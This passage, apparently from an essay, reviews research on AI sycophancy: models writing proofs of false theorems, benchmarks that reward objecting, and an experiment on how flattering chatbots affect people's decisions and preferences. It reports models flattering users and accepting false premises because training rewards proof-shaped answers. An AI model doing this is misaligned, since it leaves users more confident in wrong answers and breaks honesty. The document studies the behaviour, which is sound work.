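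A request to prove a theorem implies that the theorem is true, and the models accepted this. These errors have little to do with making anyone feel good. One possible reason is that developers may train only on problems that have valid proofs, so writing something that looks like a proof always scores at least as well as objecting. Training with an automated checker would then teach the assistant to accept whatever the question assumes, even though nobody's approval influenced the score.

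Developers can change this by including false statements and rewarding objections. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a test from MathArena, a platform that evaluates AI models on mathematics. A model gets two points only if it says the statement is false or makes clear that its proof covers a corrected version. It gets one point if it neither fully accepts the statement nor objects to it. *Euston* (2026) describes a small model trained on such statements. According to its subtitle, the training removes the sycophancy "without losing the mathematics". However, a model could do well on false theorems by rejecting true ones too.

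In mathematics, a task can be checkable even when the user can't check it. A student who needs a proof usually can't tell a good one from a fluent bad one, and she won't have a version that a proof assistant can read. *Theorist Toolbox* recommends getting verification from a source that the model can't satisfy by agreeing, which rules out another AI inclined to accept the same statement. A test protects users only if someone runs it, as with the data analyses that ran without errors but found nothing real.

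### Demand across 30 kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also measured what people thought of a more sycophantic chatbot, whereas the evidence so far in this section concerns how sycophantic models are. Each participant made ten of 30 possible decisions and, before any chat, said which way they were leaning. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, such as the tax owed under a simplified set of rates. Others depended on participants' own values, such as how much money to send to a stranger.

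The ordinary chatbot tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, including those with correct answers. All 54 other models the researchers tested also gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Flattery was therefore common even where easy checking and low emotional charge would lead us to expect little of it.

Chatting with the ordinary chatbot moved people back from the direction they already leaned by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted it would push them further that way. The effect did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and non-moral ones. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect compared with no chat at all, so the extra flattery appears to have canceled out the benefit of the advice.

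Participants disliked the more sycophantic version only slightly. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect: participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. Most people who preferred one chatbot to another were probably responding to something other than its sycophancy.

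This small penalty doesn't show that outcome feedback turns people against flattery, because participants didn't learn during the study whether their decisions were right. After each decision, they said how certain they were, guessed what others had chosen, rated the chatbot and went on to the next task. Whatever they disliked must have been visible in the conversation, as it was for the ChatGPT users who objected to the April 2025 update. Conlon and Schwardmann's main estimates combine all 30 tasks, so they don't show whether the penalty was larger for tasks with correct answers.

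People working on those tasks could have benefited from feedback. The more sycophantic chatbot left them more certain of their answers but reduced their errors by less than the ordinary one did, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. Someone calculating a tax bill could therefore end up with a less accurate figure and more confidence in it, even though the task is easy to check.

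Before each decision, participants also said whether they would rather discuss it with the chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They were more likely to want advice on tasks with a correct answer and on complex tasks, and less likely to want it on moral ones. If people behave the same way outside the experiment, they bring fewer moral questions to AI than one might expect from the argument. In line with this, people in Anthropic's sample asked for personal guidance in only about 6% of their conversations with Claude.

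Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity or ego, and they cite Cheng and colleagues' work on quarrels as a sign of this. Nearly all of Conlon and Schwardmann's own tasks belong in the left-hand column of the table. For example, a decision about how much to invest is hard to check, but few people feel insulted when a chatbot suggests a different amount.

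The experiment therefore can't show how much people want flattery when they have a strong wish to be right. In quarrels, people have that wish and checking is hard. The student who lost marks on the exam has it too, but she could look up the answer in a minute. None of these studies let someone like her choose between a flattering tutor and a candid one after she had looked.
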